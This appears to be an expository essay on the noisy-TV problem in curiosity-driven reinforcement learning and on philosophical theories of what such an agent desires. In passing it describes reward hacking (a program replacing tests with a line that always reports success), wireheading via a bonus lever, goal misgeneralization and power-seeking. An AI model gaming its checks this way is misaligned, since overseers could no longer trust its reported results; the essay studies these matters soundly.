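# What noisy-TV fixation reveals about the content of curiosity-driven desire

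## How unpredictable noise captures a curious agent

The noisy-TV problem is a failure of exploration in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Engineers sometimes give such a program extra reward for failing to predict what it observes next, because the places it predicts badly are usually the places it has not yet explored. But pure noise stays unpredictable however long the program observes it, so a television that jumps to a random channel at each press of a button never stops yielding the extra reward. The program may then fixate on the television, returning to it repeatedly at the expense of exploration or of the task its designers set.

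Researchers call this kind of extra reward curiosity. A curious person wants to know something, but the fixation on noise could mean that the program, if it wants anything, wants surprise, novelty, or only the reward signal. The fixation may resemble a compulsion, wireheading (getting a reward signal by acting on the mechanism that produces it), or the rational pursuit of a desire that the designers specified badly. All of these readings depend on what the program computes, which is fairly simple.

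### Agents, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and selects an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy gives each available action a probability in each state. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over the long run.

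Reward that comes late usually counts for less. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard formulation, in which training maximises the expected value of the discounted return:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. The value function gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows a given policy from there. A doorway with no reward can therefore have a high value because it leads to a room with one. Many learning algorithms estimate these values from experience and shift the policy towards actions with high estimates.

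Designers express the task as a reward too, for instance +1 for reaching the end of a maze and 0 for everything else. This is called the task reward, or extrinsic reward. An agent that starts out acting at random may never receive such a sparse reward, and until it does, it has no reward to learn from. One remedy is to add a bonus, or intrinsic reward, which the agent's own program computes from its observations and its model of the environment. In the simplest design, the total reward at each step is the sum of the two, and the learning algorithm treats a point of bonus the same as a point of task reward.

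### A bonus for failed predictions

The bonus behind the noisy-TV problem requires a second learner alongside the policy. This is a forward model, which takes the current observation x and the action a and gives a probability to each possible next observation x′. In the version that Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used, the bonus is

r = −log p(x′ | x, a).

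This quantity is the surprise of the observation, and it is higher when the model assigned the observation a lower probability. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An outcome the model gave probability 1/2 has 1 bit of surprise, one given probability 1/16 has 4 bits, and one given probability 1 has none.

Most implementations instead compute a squared error, r = ‖f(x, a) − x′‖², where f(x, a) is the model's single best guess. If the model's prediction is a bell curve of fixed width σ centred on that guess, −log p equals the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant, so error and surprise rank observations in the same order. In both forms, the program usually compares features of the image, a compressed description that another network computes, because individual pixels are hard to predict and mostly irrelevant.

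A forward model trains on what the agent has observed, so its errors tend to be small in familiar places and large in unfamiliar ones. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) illustrates this with a shopper looking for cheese in a huge supermarket. The shopper guesses that fish is around the corner from the meat but finds vegetables, and this surprise is a reason to look around more corners. An agent's model learns from each error, so the bonus in that place declines and the policy shifts to places where the bonus is still high.

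The curiosity bonus works rather well. Burda and colleagues trained agents on it alone, with no access to the score, and these agents still outscored a randomly acting agent in 70 to 75 per cent of 48 Atari games, depending on the features used. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the pattern of remaining bricks gets harder to predict the longer the player survives. Losing the last life brings back the uniform wall, which the model already predicts well, so the agent learned to stay alive without being rewarded for survival itself.

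Surprise differs from both novelty and information gain. A state is novel if the agent has rarely encountered it, whether or not the model predicted it. Some exploration methods reward novelty directly. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) give examples of such a reward, a bonus of 1/n or 1/√n for a state that the agent has visited n times. Information gain is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how its environment works. Someone who knows that a coin is fair, and has seen plenty of heads and tails, gets one bit of surprise from the next toss but no novelty and no information about the coin.

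The coin also illustrates two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic, or reducible, uncertainty is the kind that more data would remove, such as not knowing whether the coin is biased. Aleatoric, or irreducible, uncertainty, such as how the next toss will land, would remain after any amount of data.

### Why the noise keeps paying

Suppose that training has gone as well as it possibly could and the model's probabilities match the true ones. A next observation x′ then occurs with probability p(x′) and pays −log p(x′) when it does, so the expected bonus is

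Σ p(x′) · (−log p(x′)),

which is the definition of the entropy of the transition. As Burda and colleagues point out, an agent with a perfect model will therefore seek out the transitions with the highest entropy. A television with eight equally likely channels pays 3 bits per press to a model that has learned everything there is to learn about it. The squared-error form behaves in the same way. The best single guess is a blurred average of the channels, and the error that remains is the variance of the picture.

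If the true distribution is P and the model's distribution is q, the expected bonus is the entropy of P plus the relative entropy between P and q, which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Learning can shrink only the relative entropy. In a deterministic environment the entropy of P is zero, so the whole bonus comes from what the model has yet to learn. Noise adds entropy that learning cannot remove, and the total does not show how much of the bonus comes from each term.

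Unpredictable noise can come to offer an agent more surprise than a place it is learning about. For example, a corridor gives the agent 4 bits of surprise on the first visit, and this amount halves with each later visit because the agent's model is learning the corridor. A screen next to the corridor shows the result of a fair coin flip whenever the agent presses a button, and the model already gives each result a probability of one half.

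| Visit or press | Corridor (bits) | Coin-flip screen (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1 |

The corridor gives more reward at first, the two tie on the third visit, and the screen gives more from the fourth. The corridor's total never exceeds 8 bits, however often the agent walks it, and the screen's total passes 8 bits at the ninth press. Discounting makes little difference to when the agent switches. An agent with γ = 0, which counts only the next reward, switches to the screen at the same point as a far-sighted one. Discounting does change how large the gap looks. At γ = 0.99, pressing the button forever is worth 100 bits, while walking the corridor forever is worth about 7.9.

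None of this requires the agent to plan. Early in training it presses the button by chance and collects a bonus, and the learning algorithm raises the estimated value of standing near the screen. The policy shifts a little, so the agent presses the button more often. The same happens everywhere else the agent visits, but there the estimates come down again as the model improves, which leaves the screen with a higher value relative to other places.

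The entropy result guarantees that the screen keeps producing a bonus, but whether that bonus outweighs the task reward depends on the scale of the two. Suppose that an exit ends the episode with a task reward of 50 and lies 20 steps from the screen, along a path the model predicts perfectly. At γ = 0.99, walking to the exit is worth about 41 and staying at the screen is worth 100, so the policy that maximises return stays. If the designers multiply the bonus by 0.01 before adding it, a weight that Burda and colleagues used in some of their Atari runs, staying is worth only 1 and the policy that maximises return takes the exit.

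### Schmidhuber's two papers of 1991

The noisy-TV problem is nearly as old as the method of rewarding an agent for failed predictions. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) proposed rewarding a controller whenever the expectations of its world model failed to match reality. As the model learned from these mismatches, the reward for provoking them would fall, and the controller would become "bored" and turn to parts of the environment the model could not yet predict. In the implementation, the world model had an extra output unit that estimated the model's own error, and the controller's goal was to activate that unit.

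In a second paper from the same year, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) identified the flaw. In a non-deterministic environment, the controller will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable and keep receiving reward, even though nobody can expect the world model to improve. The paper defines curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment". By that definition, the first design rewarded the wrong thing, because prediction error is only a sign that improvement may be possible. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the improvement itself, which later authors call learning progress.

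Schmidhuber wrote in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (2010) that the original design had "implicitly and optimistically" assumed that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high. The paper contrasts an agent sitting in the dark, where everything soon becomes predictable, with one watching a screen of white noise, which never does. In the information-theoretic sense, the dark room yields almost no surprise and the screen yields a great deal, yet neither gives the agent anything to learn.

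### The maze experiment of 2018

The noisy TV was mainly a thought experiment for a long time, until Burda and colleagues tested it in a simulated three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It earned a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. Agents with only this task reward never found the goal in any trial, whereas agents that also received the prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel.

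They ran the test with two kinds of features. Random features come from an untrained network with random weights. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network that learns to infer, from two successive observations, which action the agent took between them. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) had introduced the second kind as a defence against noise, using the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. A model that predicts pixels will keep failing to predict the leaves, and the agent falls into what the paper calls an "artificial curiosity trap". But the agent's actions don't affect the leaves, so a network that only has to identify those actions does not need to represent the leaves, and the failed predictions no longer add to the bonus.

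A television with a remote control is a harder case because the picture changes when the agent presses a button. Representing the screen therefore helps a network tell a button press from a step forward. The agent's own action triggers the randomness, and as Burda and colleagues remark, an agent in that position can reward itself without making actual progress.

With the television in the maze, learning slowed drastically, but when the experiment ran long enough, the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. Harri Edwards, a co-author of the paper, told the news site Quartz that the agent at times left the television, though only when its surroundings offered something more interesting than the next channel. This fits the corridor example, since an unexplored room can give more reward than a channel change for a while. Once an agent has found the goal, the task reward also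 counts toward its total. Either reward could explain the late successes, but the experiment did not separate them.

Accounts of the problem tend to be stronger than the measured result. Savinov and Lillicrap, describing the same set-up, write that a surprise-seeking agent would eventually stay in front of the television for ever, which is a fair statement of the thought experiment. "Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" reports a long delay in one maze, built for the purpose because the effect had not appeared in any of the study's experiments on games. Most of its 54 environments were games, and in games made for human players the unpredictable parts tend to lie in the direction of progress.

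### Noise without randomness

The screen in these examples is random, but the bonus depends only on the model's errors, which can persist for other reasons. In their paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error. First, the model may have seen too few similar cases, and error from this source is a useful guide to exploration. Second, the outcome may be random. Third, the model may lack necessary information or be too simple to represent the rule behind the outcome. Fourth, training may fail to find the right settings even though the model could represent the rule. The last three can keep the error high no matter how many times the agent visits.

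A predictable process can look random to an agent that lacks information about it. Suppose a timer in a locked room switches a lamp on and off according to a long, complicated schedule. An engineer who has read the schedule can predict the lamp perfectly. An agent that sees only the lamp and remembers only the last few seconds may do no better than guessing, and each change then rewards it about as much as a coin flip would. Limits of the agent's model have the same effect. Schmidhuber gives the example of the decimal expansion of π, which a very short program can compute in full, but whose next digit no simple statistical learner will predict better than chance from the digits just before it. A screen that displayed π one digit at a time would be a noisy TV for such a learner, but not for an agent that used the short program.

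Savinov and Lillicrap found an unintended case of this in DMLab, a simulated three-dimensional environment where their agents searched mazes for a valuable item. DMLab equips the agent with a laser-like gadget for tagging walls, which was useless for the search. Yet an agent with Pathak and colleagues' bonus spent much of its time firing the gadget at the walls, because the forward model kept failing to predict the marks it made. Predicting them should have been possible in theory, but the model apparently hadn't learned enough physics to do it.

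## How theories of desire decide what an agent wants

The agent that kept firing a useless gadget at the walls may have wanted marks on the walls, surprise, the bonus, or nothing at all. We can't tell which from its program alone, because the program contains rewards, estimates and updates but nothing labeled as a desire. To work out what the agent wanted, if anything, we also need a theory of desire that explains what makes a state of a system a desire and what makes it a desire for one thing rather than another.

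The content of a desire is the condition that would satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the example of Nora, who desires tea. Presumably, neither owning a cup of tea she never drinks nor drinking one years from now would satisfy her. A sleeping pill might end her craving without satisfying it. An agent in front of a noisy TV could likewise want any of several things. Each press of the button changes the picture, produces an observation to which the agent's model assigned a low probability, and adds a bonus to the agent's return. The early presses also improve the model's estimate of how often each channel comes up.

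### Desire as a disposition to act

According to the most widely held theory, desires are dispositions to act. In its simplest version, an organism desires p if it is disposed to act in ways that bring about p. This standard gives the captured agent too many desires. It is disposed to change the channel, and by the same act to cause a prediction error in its model, collect a bonus and push down a button. The theory gives no reason to pick one of these over the others.

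On the simple version, it is also hard to tell a desire from a tic. A woman who stutters is disposed to act in ways that produce a stutter, but she doesn't want to stutter. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) recounts a similar case from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman turns on every radio he comes across, but he gets no pleasure from doing so and can give no reason for it. An agent that presses the same button thousands of times looks a lot like Radioman.

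Defenders of the theory usually reply that to desire p is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring about p. Adding belief excludes the stutter, but not Dennis Stampe's example of a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and who serves that way because the belief makes him nervous. Some action theorists therefore add that a desire must have the function of producing the action, since a belief about double faults does not have the function of producing them.

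If a theory defines desire partly in terms of belief, what the captured agent wants depends on how its program selects actions. The agents that Burda and colleagues trained had a forward model, whose predictions look like beliefs about what each action will lead to. But the program used that model only to calculate the bonus, and the policy did not use it when choosing an action. Estimates of future reward did shape the policy. If those estimates count as beliefs, they are beliefs about reward, so the agent acts to bring about reward. Otherwise, the agent has no beliefs of the right kind and therefore no desires. An agent whose program used its forward model to look ahead for surprising outcomes could behave identically at the television but count as wanting something different.

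### Desire as what drives learning

Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) starts from learning instead of action. In the version that he and Nomy Arpaly defend in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), to desire P for its own sake is "to constitute P as a reward". A reward in this sense is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. As Pober describes it, a reward system continuously computes actual and expected reward. When actual reward exceeds expected reward, the difference acts as a learning signal that makes the preceding behaviour more likely. The desire is the lasting arrangement by which a representation of P contributes to such signals, so a person can have it while asleep.

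Reinforcement learning contains an explicit version of this. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes Q-learning, a method that stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step the program computes an error,

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

and moves the old estimate in the direction of that error. R is the reward just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new state. For the coin-flip screen at γ = 0.99, the estimate settles at 100, and the error is then 1 + 99 − 100 = 0. The agent still receives its reward at every press but has nothing more to learn about the value of pressing. On the reward theory it keeps its desire all the same, because the arrangement that makes R depend on surprise is still in place.

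Critics usually object that the theory leaves out everything people associate with desire. On this theory, a creature could desire sunny days without enjoying them, minding clouds or doing anything to bring the sun out, so long as representations of sunny days drove its learning. Arpaly and Schroeder reply that desire is a natural kind, like water. People learn the word "water" without learning about H₂O, but water turned out to be H₂O. Likewise, desire is whatever causes the familiar actions, feelings and thoughts, and they take that cause to be the reward system in people.

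This reply allows for desires in machines. Tan (2019) concludes in *Can Machines Have Desires?* that some reinforcement-learning models could have desires without emotions or any disposition to move, provided that the models can represent what they treat as a reward. But the human reward system is identified with desire because it causes feelings and thoughts as well as actions, so a program that shares only the learning rule may not belong to the same kind. Pober defines the reward system by its function, and that definition would include the program.

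The curiosity bonus fits Tan's proviso about representation better than the task reward does. In a maze, the simulator detects that the agent has reached the goal and gives it a +1, whether or not the agent represents the goal. But the program computes the bonus by comparing its own prediction with its own features of what the agent observed. A mismatch between them triggers the bonus, and nothing in the calculation refers to televisions. So on the original reward theory, surprise is the best candidate for what an agent fixated on the television desires for its own sake.

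This argument has a gap, though. The program represents a prediction and an observation, but it may represent that they differ only through the number that serves as the reward. In that case, the system has no separate P to treat as a reward, and the number itself becomes a candidate for that role. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) instead treats reward as evidence, so on that account the agent would want something beyond the number.

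### Desire as expected reward

Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but locates them in expected rather than received reward. Two characters illustrate the difference. Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, tries them to be polite, and loves them. Homer remembers adoring Milky Way bars as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it far too sweet. On the original theory, Marge desired frog legs all along and Homer did not desire the Milky Way. Pober thinks both results are wrong. Arpaly and Schroeder could answer that Marge desired things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Pober grants that this is coherent, but it does not give Marge and Homer the desires they seem to have.

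Pober's main argument is that desires motivate people to get things, so a desire has to be active before its object arrives, but the received-reward computation responds only once the object has arrived. In an experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues (1992), monkeys got apple juice for pressing the left-hand lever when a light blinked. Early on, their dopamine neurons fired when the juice came. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the neurons fired at the light and no longer at the juice. Pober concludes that to desire P is to expect, through the reward system, that P will be rewarding.

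Arpaly and Schroeder had considered and rejected this option, because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober replies using Bence Nanay's distinction between what a representation describes and how its owner uses it. Someone can both believe and desire that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. If the day is grey, the person should give up the belief, but to satisfy the desire they should change the weather, if they have a machine that can do so. So a desire could have the same content as a prediction and differ from it only in how it is used.

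A reinforcement-learning program revises a value estimate when the reward falls short, as one would revise a belief. It also shifts its policy towards actions with high estimates, as one would act on a desire. Philosophers sometimes call a state with both roles a "besire".

The two reward theories disagree about what the captured agent desires if someone freezes the television on one channel. The model soon predicts the picture and the bonus falls to about zero, but the estimated value of pressing the button is still near 100. If the program corrects this estimate by a tenth of the error at each press, the first unrewarded press lowers it only to 99.9, and halving it takes almost 700 presses. The agent keeps pressing in the meantime if nothing nearby has a higher estimate. On Pober's theory, it still desires what the television used to provide, much as Homer desired the Milky Way. On the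 original theory, the frozen picture is no longer an instance of anything it desires.

It is harder to identify what the agent expects to be rewarding. Pober distinguishes the object of a desire from the cues that predict it. When a light predicts juice, the monkey responds to the light but desires the juice. By analogy, the television would be the cue and surprise would be the object. But Pober also requires the system to link its representation of the cue to its representation of the object, and a simple value function has no such link. It assigns a high number to being near the screen but doesn't store why the number is high. Since the number is attached only to the television, the agent either does not meet Pober's condition or desires the television itself.

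### Basic and derived desires

These verdicts conflict less if the agent's desire for surprise is a different kind from its desire for the television. In *Reinforcement learning*, Haas uses coffee to distinguish reward from expected value. Drinking the coffee is rewarding. Grinding the beans is not, but it has a high expected value because it leads to the coffee. Schroeder meant his theory to cover only things an agent desires for their own sake. In Haas's theory, either reward or expected value can constitute a desire, so it also covers wanting to grind the beans.

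A basic desire is for whatever the reward function rewards directly, and a derived desire is for whatever the value function has come to assign high value as a result. The captured agent might have a basic desire for surprise and a derived desire for the television. Its desire to walk down the corridor towards the television would also be derived, because walking there is a means to watching it. But each change of channel is itself a surprising event, so watching the television is an instance of surprise and not quite a means to it. Philosophers call a desire for an instance of something one already wants a "realizer desire".

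Experience can change an agent's derived desires without changing its basic one. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada describes the reward function as fixing what the agent seeks for its own sake, and argues that reinforcement learning cannot revise this function because it is the standard for every revision. An agent could therefore lose all interest in televisions and still fixate on the next source of noise.

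People may be less rigid than a curiosity-driven agent. Sripada suggests that an object in the world can become a source of reward signals through attachment. His example is a fan of the Detroit Lions football team who became attached to the team by watching games with his father and friends, and then found its success directly rewarding. A curiosity bonus includes no such process, so the agent's interest in the television stays derived however long it watches.

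### Goals from a history of learning

In Fred Dretske's theory, whether an output is an action depends on how the system came to produce it. An internal state of the system must correlate with some feature of the environment, the system must have learned to produce the output when in that state, and the correlation must be part of the reason it learned to. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets these conditions. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and it learns to peck in that state because doing so brings food.

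Butlin objects that the theory is too permissive. AlexNet, a program that sorts images into 1,000 categories, also learned to produce particular outputs in response to internal states that correlate with, say, pandas. Yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. During its training, engineers supplied the correct label for each image, and its answer to one image had no effect on which image came next. A reinforcement-learning agent, by contrast, learns from how its outputs affect what it encounters later. It may learn to take an unrewarded step because that step leads to a rewarded one. Butlin therefore attributes agency, and with it goals, only to systems whose learning is sensitive to this kind of instrumental value.

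Butlin excludes systems that only learn which of several options brings the most reward in an unchanging situation. The captured agent would probably not qualify, then, if engineers fixed it in front of the screen with a choice of buttons and no press affected what later presses could bring. It qualifies if it had to learn its way through a maze to the screen.

Daniel Dennett asked why agency should require learning when evolution or design could produce the same arrangement. One reply is that thermostats would then be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying and says that a full defence of the learning requirement would need more, but he grants Dretske the point. A harder case is the swampman, a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp. Because it has no history, the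 theory implies that it is not yet an agent, even though it behaves exactly like one, and Butlin accepts this implication.

Butlin explains an agent's outputs by their contribution to greater reward over an episode. On this account, the agent fixated on the noisy TV would have the goal of greater reward, including the curiosity bonus. But the agent kept pressing the button because each press changed the picture, the new picture differed from the prediction, and the prediction error produced the bonus. Every step helped preserve the habit. Butlin picks out the last step because the learning rule responds to reward, and he says the account is not meant to describe what it is to have a goal in mind. It shows that the agent has a goal in a minimal sense, but not that the agent wants the reward signal rather than what causes it.

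### The sceptic's case

A sceptic can deny that a curiosity-driven agent has any desires to interpret. On this view, "reward" is the engineers' name for a number used to adjust a program's settings, and nothing goes well or badly for the program when that number changes. The talk abstract *Desire homuncularism* develops a similar view, in which complex desires about the world must be built out of simpler ones. Systems like AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, seem to lack this structure and so do not "really care". An agent trained only on a curiosity bonus would be an extreme case, because it has no hunger or fear for its curiosity to serve.

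This argument depends on the premise that desire requires stakes. On both the reward theory and Butlin's theory, desire does not require stakes. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for desires in language models by examining internal representations and dispositions to act, and a system could have both with nothing at stake for it.

The more difficult argument is that even if the agent has some desire, that desire has no determinate content. In a deterministic maze, surprising observations, meaning those the model predicts badly, also tend to improve the model, and the program gives a reward for them. The agent therefore gets knowledge, surprise and reward together throughout training. A desire for any of the three would explain everything the agent learned to do, so nothing in its training could have made it desire one of them in particular.

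Philosophers of mind illustrate this problem with a frog. A frog snaps at small dark things that move across its field of view, and in a pond most of them are flies. If it snaps at a lead pellet, it has made a mistake if the snap is aimed at flies, but not if it is aimed at small dark things. Natural selection doesn't seem to settle which is the target, because the meals that kept the frog's ancestors alive were both flies and small dark things.

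*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines a "training-compatible goal set" as the reward functions that fit what a trained agent would do in the states it visited during training. Its example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin at the end of each level. A reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level both fit the agent's behavior in training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

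Some of this indeterminacy is harmless. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, note that a set of preferences never fixes a single reward function. Two functions can assign very different numbers and still express the same goal, as long as they rank every outcome in the same order. Knowledge, surprise and signal are different goals because they rank some outcomes differently.

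The sceptic's argument is also weaker for agents that have trained with a noisy TV. Once such an agent's model has learned the channel probabilities, further button presses bring surprise and a bonus but no knowledge. The learning algorithm goes on reinforcing these presses, and the agent's history contains thousands of them. This is evidence against the view that the agent wants knowledge, at least if history determines what an agent wants. It doesn't help to decide between surprise and the bonus, which still occur together because the program calculates the bonus from surprise. Unlike a biologist studying a frog, an engineer can read this calculation line by line, but the code only shows how surprise leads to the bonus and doesn't show which of them the agent wants.

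### Four tests

A natural way to tell which desire an agent has is to put it in situations where the candidate desires would lead to different behaviour. Psychologists already do something similar to tell goals from habits. In reward devaluation, as Abel and Ho describe it, an experimenter makes an outcome stop being rewarding, for instance by moving the water in a rat's maze. If the rat soon stops going to the old location, that is evidence that a goal guided its behaviour. The four tests below are this report's proposal, not an established procedure.

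In the random-source test, the agent's model learns that the television is random, and the policy receives that result as an input. The policy needs this input because, in the ordinary case, an agent fixated on the television may already model the channels perfectly while its policy has no information that the remaining error is irreducible. In the free-bonus test, a lever gives the agent the curiosity bonus even though the agent observes exactly what its model predicted. Pulling the lever would be close to wireheading. In the damaged-predictor test, the agent can erase what its forward model has learned. Another test subtracts a growing amount of task reward each time the agent presses the television's button.

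| Test | If it wants knowledge | If it wants surprise | If it wants the bonus signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random source | Leaves | Keeps watching | Keeps watching |
| Free bonus | Ignores the lever | Ignores the lever | Pulls the lever |
| Damaged predictor | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| Cost | Leaves at any cost once it has nothing to learn | Pays up to what the surprise is worth to it | Pays up to the size of the bonus |

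An agent that seeks surprise has as much reason to damage its predictor as one that cares only about its signal. The corridor from the earlier example gives 4 bits on a first visit. If the agent can erase its model in one step and walk the corridor in another, it can average 2 bits a step, twice what it gets from the coin-flip screen. The surprise is real, because the agent fails to predict the corridor. Only the free-bonus test separates a desire for surprise from a desire for the signal. Refusing to damage the predictor would suggest that the agent wants knowledge, though an agent that wanted to learn, and didn't care about knowing, might erase its model in order to learn everything again.

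Testing how much an agent will give up to get what it wants is better evidence of its control over the desire than of what the desire is for. An agent that seeks surprise and one that seeks the signal would both stop when they had to give up too much. An agent that continued well beyond that point would look compulsive, whatever it was seeking. If the sceptic is right, the four results need not form a pattern, and two agents with the same training but different random starting weights might produce different results.

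The results would be easy to misread, since an agent trained by trial and error may fail a test only because it has never met the situation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a policy that reliably goes to where the goal was during training, even after the goal has moved. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that policies that did badly on levels that separate the true goal from a proxy were still capable enough to pursue the proxy on those levels. Similarly, an agent that walks past the free-bonus lever may be indifferent to the bonus, or it may have no way to tell what the lever does.

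Letting the agent practise on the lever would spoil the free-bonus test. The learning algorithm raises the value of anything that gives a bonus, so after enough pulls almost any reinforcement-learning agent would prefer a lever that gave a larger bonus than the television. That preference would be a new derived desire created by the test and would not show what the agent wanted before. The test therefore works best on an agent that plans with a model of its environment and can work out what the lever does before pulling it. Experimenters could teach such an agent to use levers for some unrelated outcome, teach it separately which devices give a bonus, and then record its first choice with learning switched off. A simple agent with only a policy and a value function can't combine the two lessons, so its first choice would reveal little about whether it wanted surprise or the signal.

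## The case that the agent wants knowledge

On the knowledge reading, an agent fixated on a noisy TV wants to learn, but the noise misleads it about where there is something to learn. The agent learns nothing more from the TV once its model accurately predicts how often each channel comes up. This doesn't rule out a desire for knowledge, because people can want something and look for it in the wrong place, as when a prospector who wants gold spends years digging up pyrite.

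### The purpose of the bonus

The researchers who designed the bonus meant it to reward learning. Burda and colleagues set out to give the agent a reward "relating to how informative the transition was", and then use surprise to calculate it. Surprise is much easier to measure than learning. A program needs only a prediction and an observation to measure surprise, but to measure learning it has to compare the model's predictions before and after an update. As Nagel (2023) notes in *Natural curiosity*, Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to do this. The bonus therefore rewards error as a sign that something is left to learn.

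This is good evidence of what the designers wanted, but the agent may want something else. *Reward Function Design* describes a program that is rewarded for writing code that passes a set of tests. The program can get a high score by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success. If the designers' purpose determined what the program wanted, we would have to say it wanted to write working code and was merely bad at it. The knowledge reading needs some connection between the purpose of the bonus and the agent itself.

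### Surprise as a marker of learning

The philosopher Jennifer Nagel argues that curiosity in animals is an intrinsic desire to gain knowledge, and that it works by making surprise rewarding. This desire seems to be independent of hunger. Rats that had gone 24 hours without food ignored the food in their cages until they had explored some fresh bedding. Octopuses touched plastic toys equally often whether or not they were hungry, although they touched food more when hungry.

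Nagel compares surprise to the bodily signal behind thirst. Neurons in the forebrain measure ion concentration, and an animal drinks when it changes in the wrong direction. But the function of thirst is to keep the whole body hydrated, and ion concentration is only a proxy for hydration. Similarly, the brain detects surprise directly, but surprise usually marks a gain in knowledge, and Nagel thinks the function of curiosity is to produce that gain.

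Natural selection could have favoured a desire for knowledge, because animals find food and mates too rarely to learn everything they need to know from those rewards alone. Nagel illustrates this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which random actions reach the first reward about once in 500,000 attempts. MuZero, a 2020 program that learned from the game score alone, had not scored a point after a million rounds of training. An average person scores about 4,700.

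The same argument seems to apply to the curiosity bonus. Engineers kept using it because agents that sought out prediction errors learned their way around mazes and games. If a desire is for whatever effect explains why the mechanism behind it survived, these agents want to learn. The thousands of button presses that taught an agent nothing wouldn't count against this, because they shaped that agent's habits but don't explain why engineers kept the bonus.

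However, it isn't clear that this history makes learning the function of the bonus. Burda and colleagues judged their agents mainly by game score, which they regarded as only a proxy for exploration. If engineers kept the bonus because it raised scores, its function may be to raise scores. The same difficulty applies to animals, since knowledge helped their ancestors only by helping them to survive and reproduce. Seeking surprise can lead to knowledge, and knowledge can aid survival, so we need some further reason to identify knowledge as the function.

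Peter Carruthers, whose work Nagel discusses, raised a different objection in 2018. Fear makes an animal run away, which normally brings it to safety, but the animal need not represent safety to be afraid. Curiosity could likewise lead to knowledge without being a desire for it. Carruthers has since accepted that curious animals have signals with the contents "not known" and "learning is happening", because an animal can only get better at satisfying its curiosity if learning triggers a reward. The standard curiosity bonus resembles the "not known" signal. The forward model learns, but the policy receives no signal that this is happening.

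Nagel's use of the word "surprise" also makes the bonus a poor match for natural curiosity. For Nagel, an event is surprising if it violates an expectation, so white noise is unsurprising because the viewer doesn't expect any particular picture. With a perfect model of an eight-channel television, each press produces the expected 3 bits of surprisal, so nothing surprising happens in Nagel's sense. An animal that found only violated expectations rewarding would get bored of the television. However, Nagel elsewhere calls coin flips and random channel changes mildly surprising, and accepts that artificial agents can get stuck on them.

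### Thirst before a mirage

A desire can lead to the wrong action without changing its object. A thirsty traveller who walks towards a mirage still wants water. Likewise, if the agent wanted knowledge before it found the television, the fact that it now presses a useless button doesn't show that its desire has changed.

The traveller, though, arrives to find nothing to drink and stays thirsty, whereas the agent gets its bonus at every press. The agent is more like Nora after the sleeping pill, which ended her craving for tea without satisfying it.

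The traveller also falsely believes that there is water ahead, whereas the agent's forward model may be exactly right about the television. Its value estimates may be right too if they estimate future bonus, since the coin-flip screen really is worth the estimated 100 bits. So if the noise misleads the agent, its value estimates must be about something other than the bonus.

### Evidentialism about reward

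De Font-Reaulx's evidentialism about reward explains how value estimates could be about something else. His doctoral dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, has a chapter on the view called "Reward is Evidence of Value", and he presented it in May 2026 at UMass Amherst's *First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*. The next talk was David Rattray's "What's so rewarding about curiosity?", which the programme lists by title only. Rattray works on how an organism's agency depends on its capacity to represent its environment.

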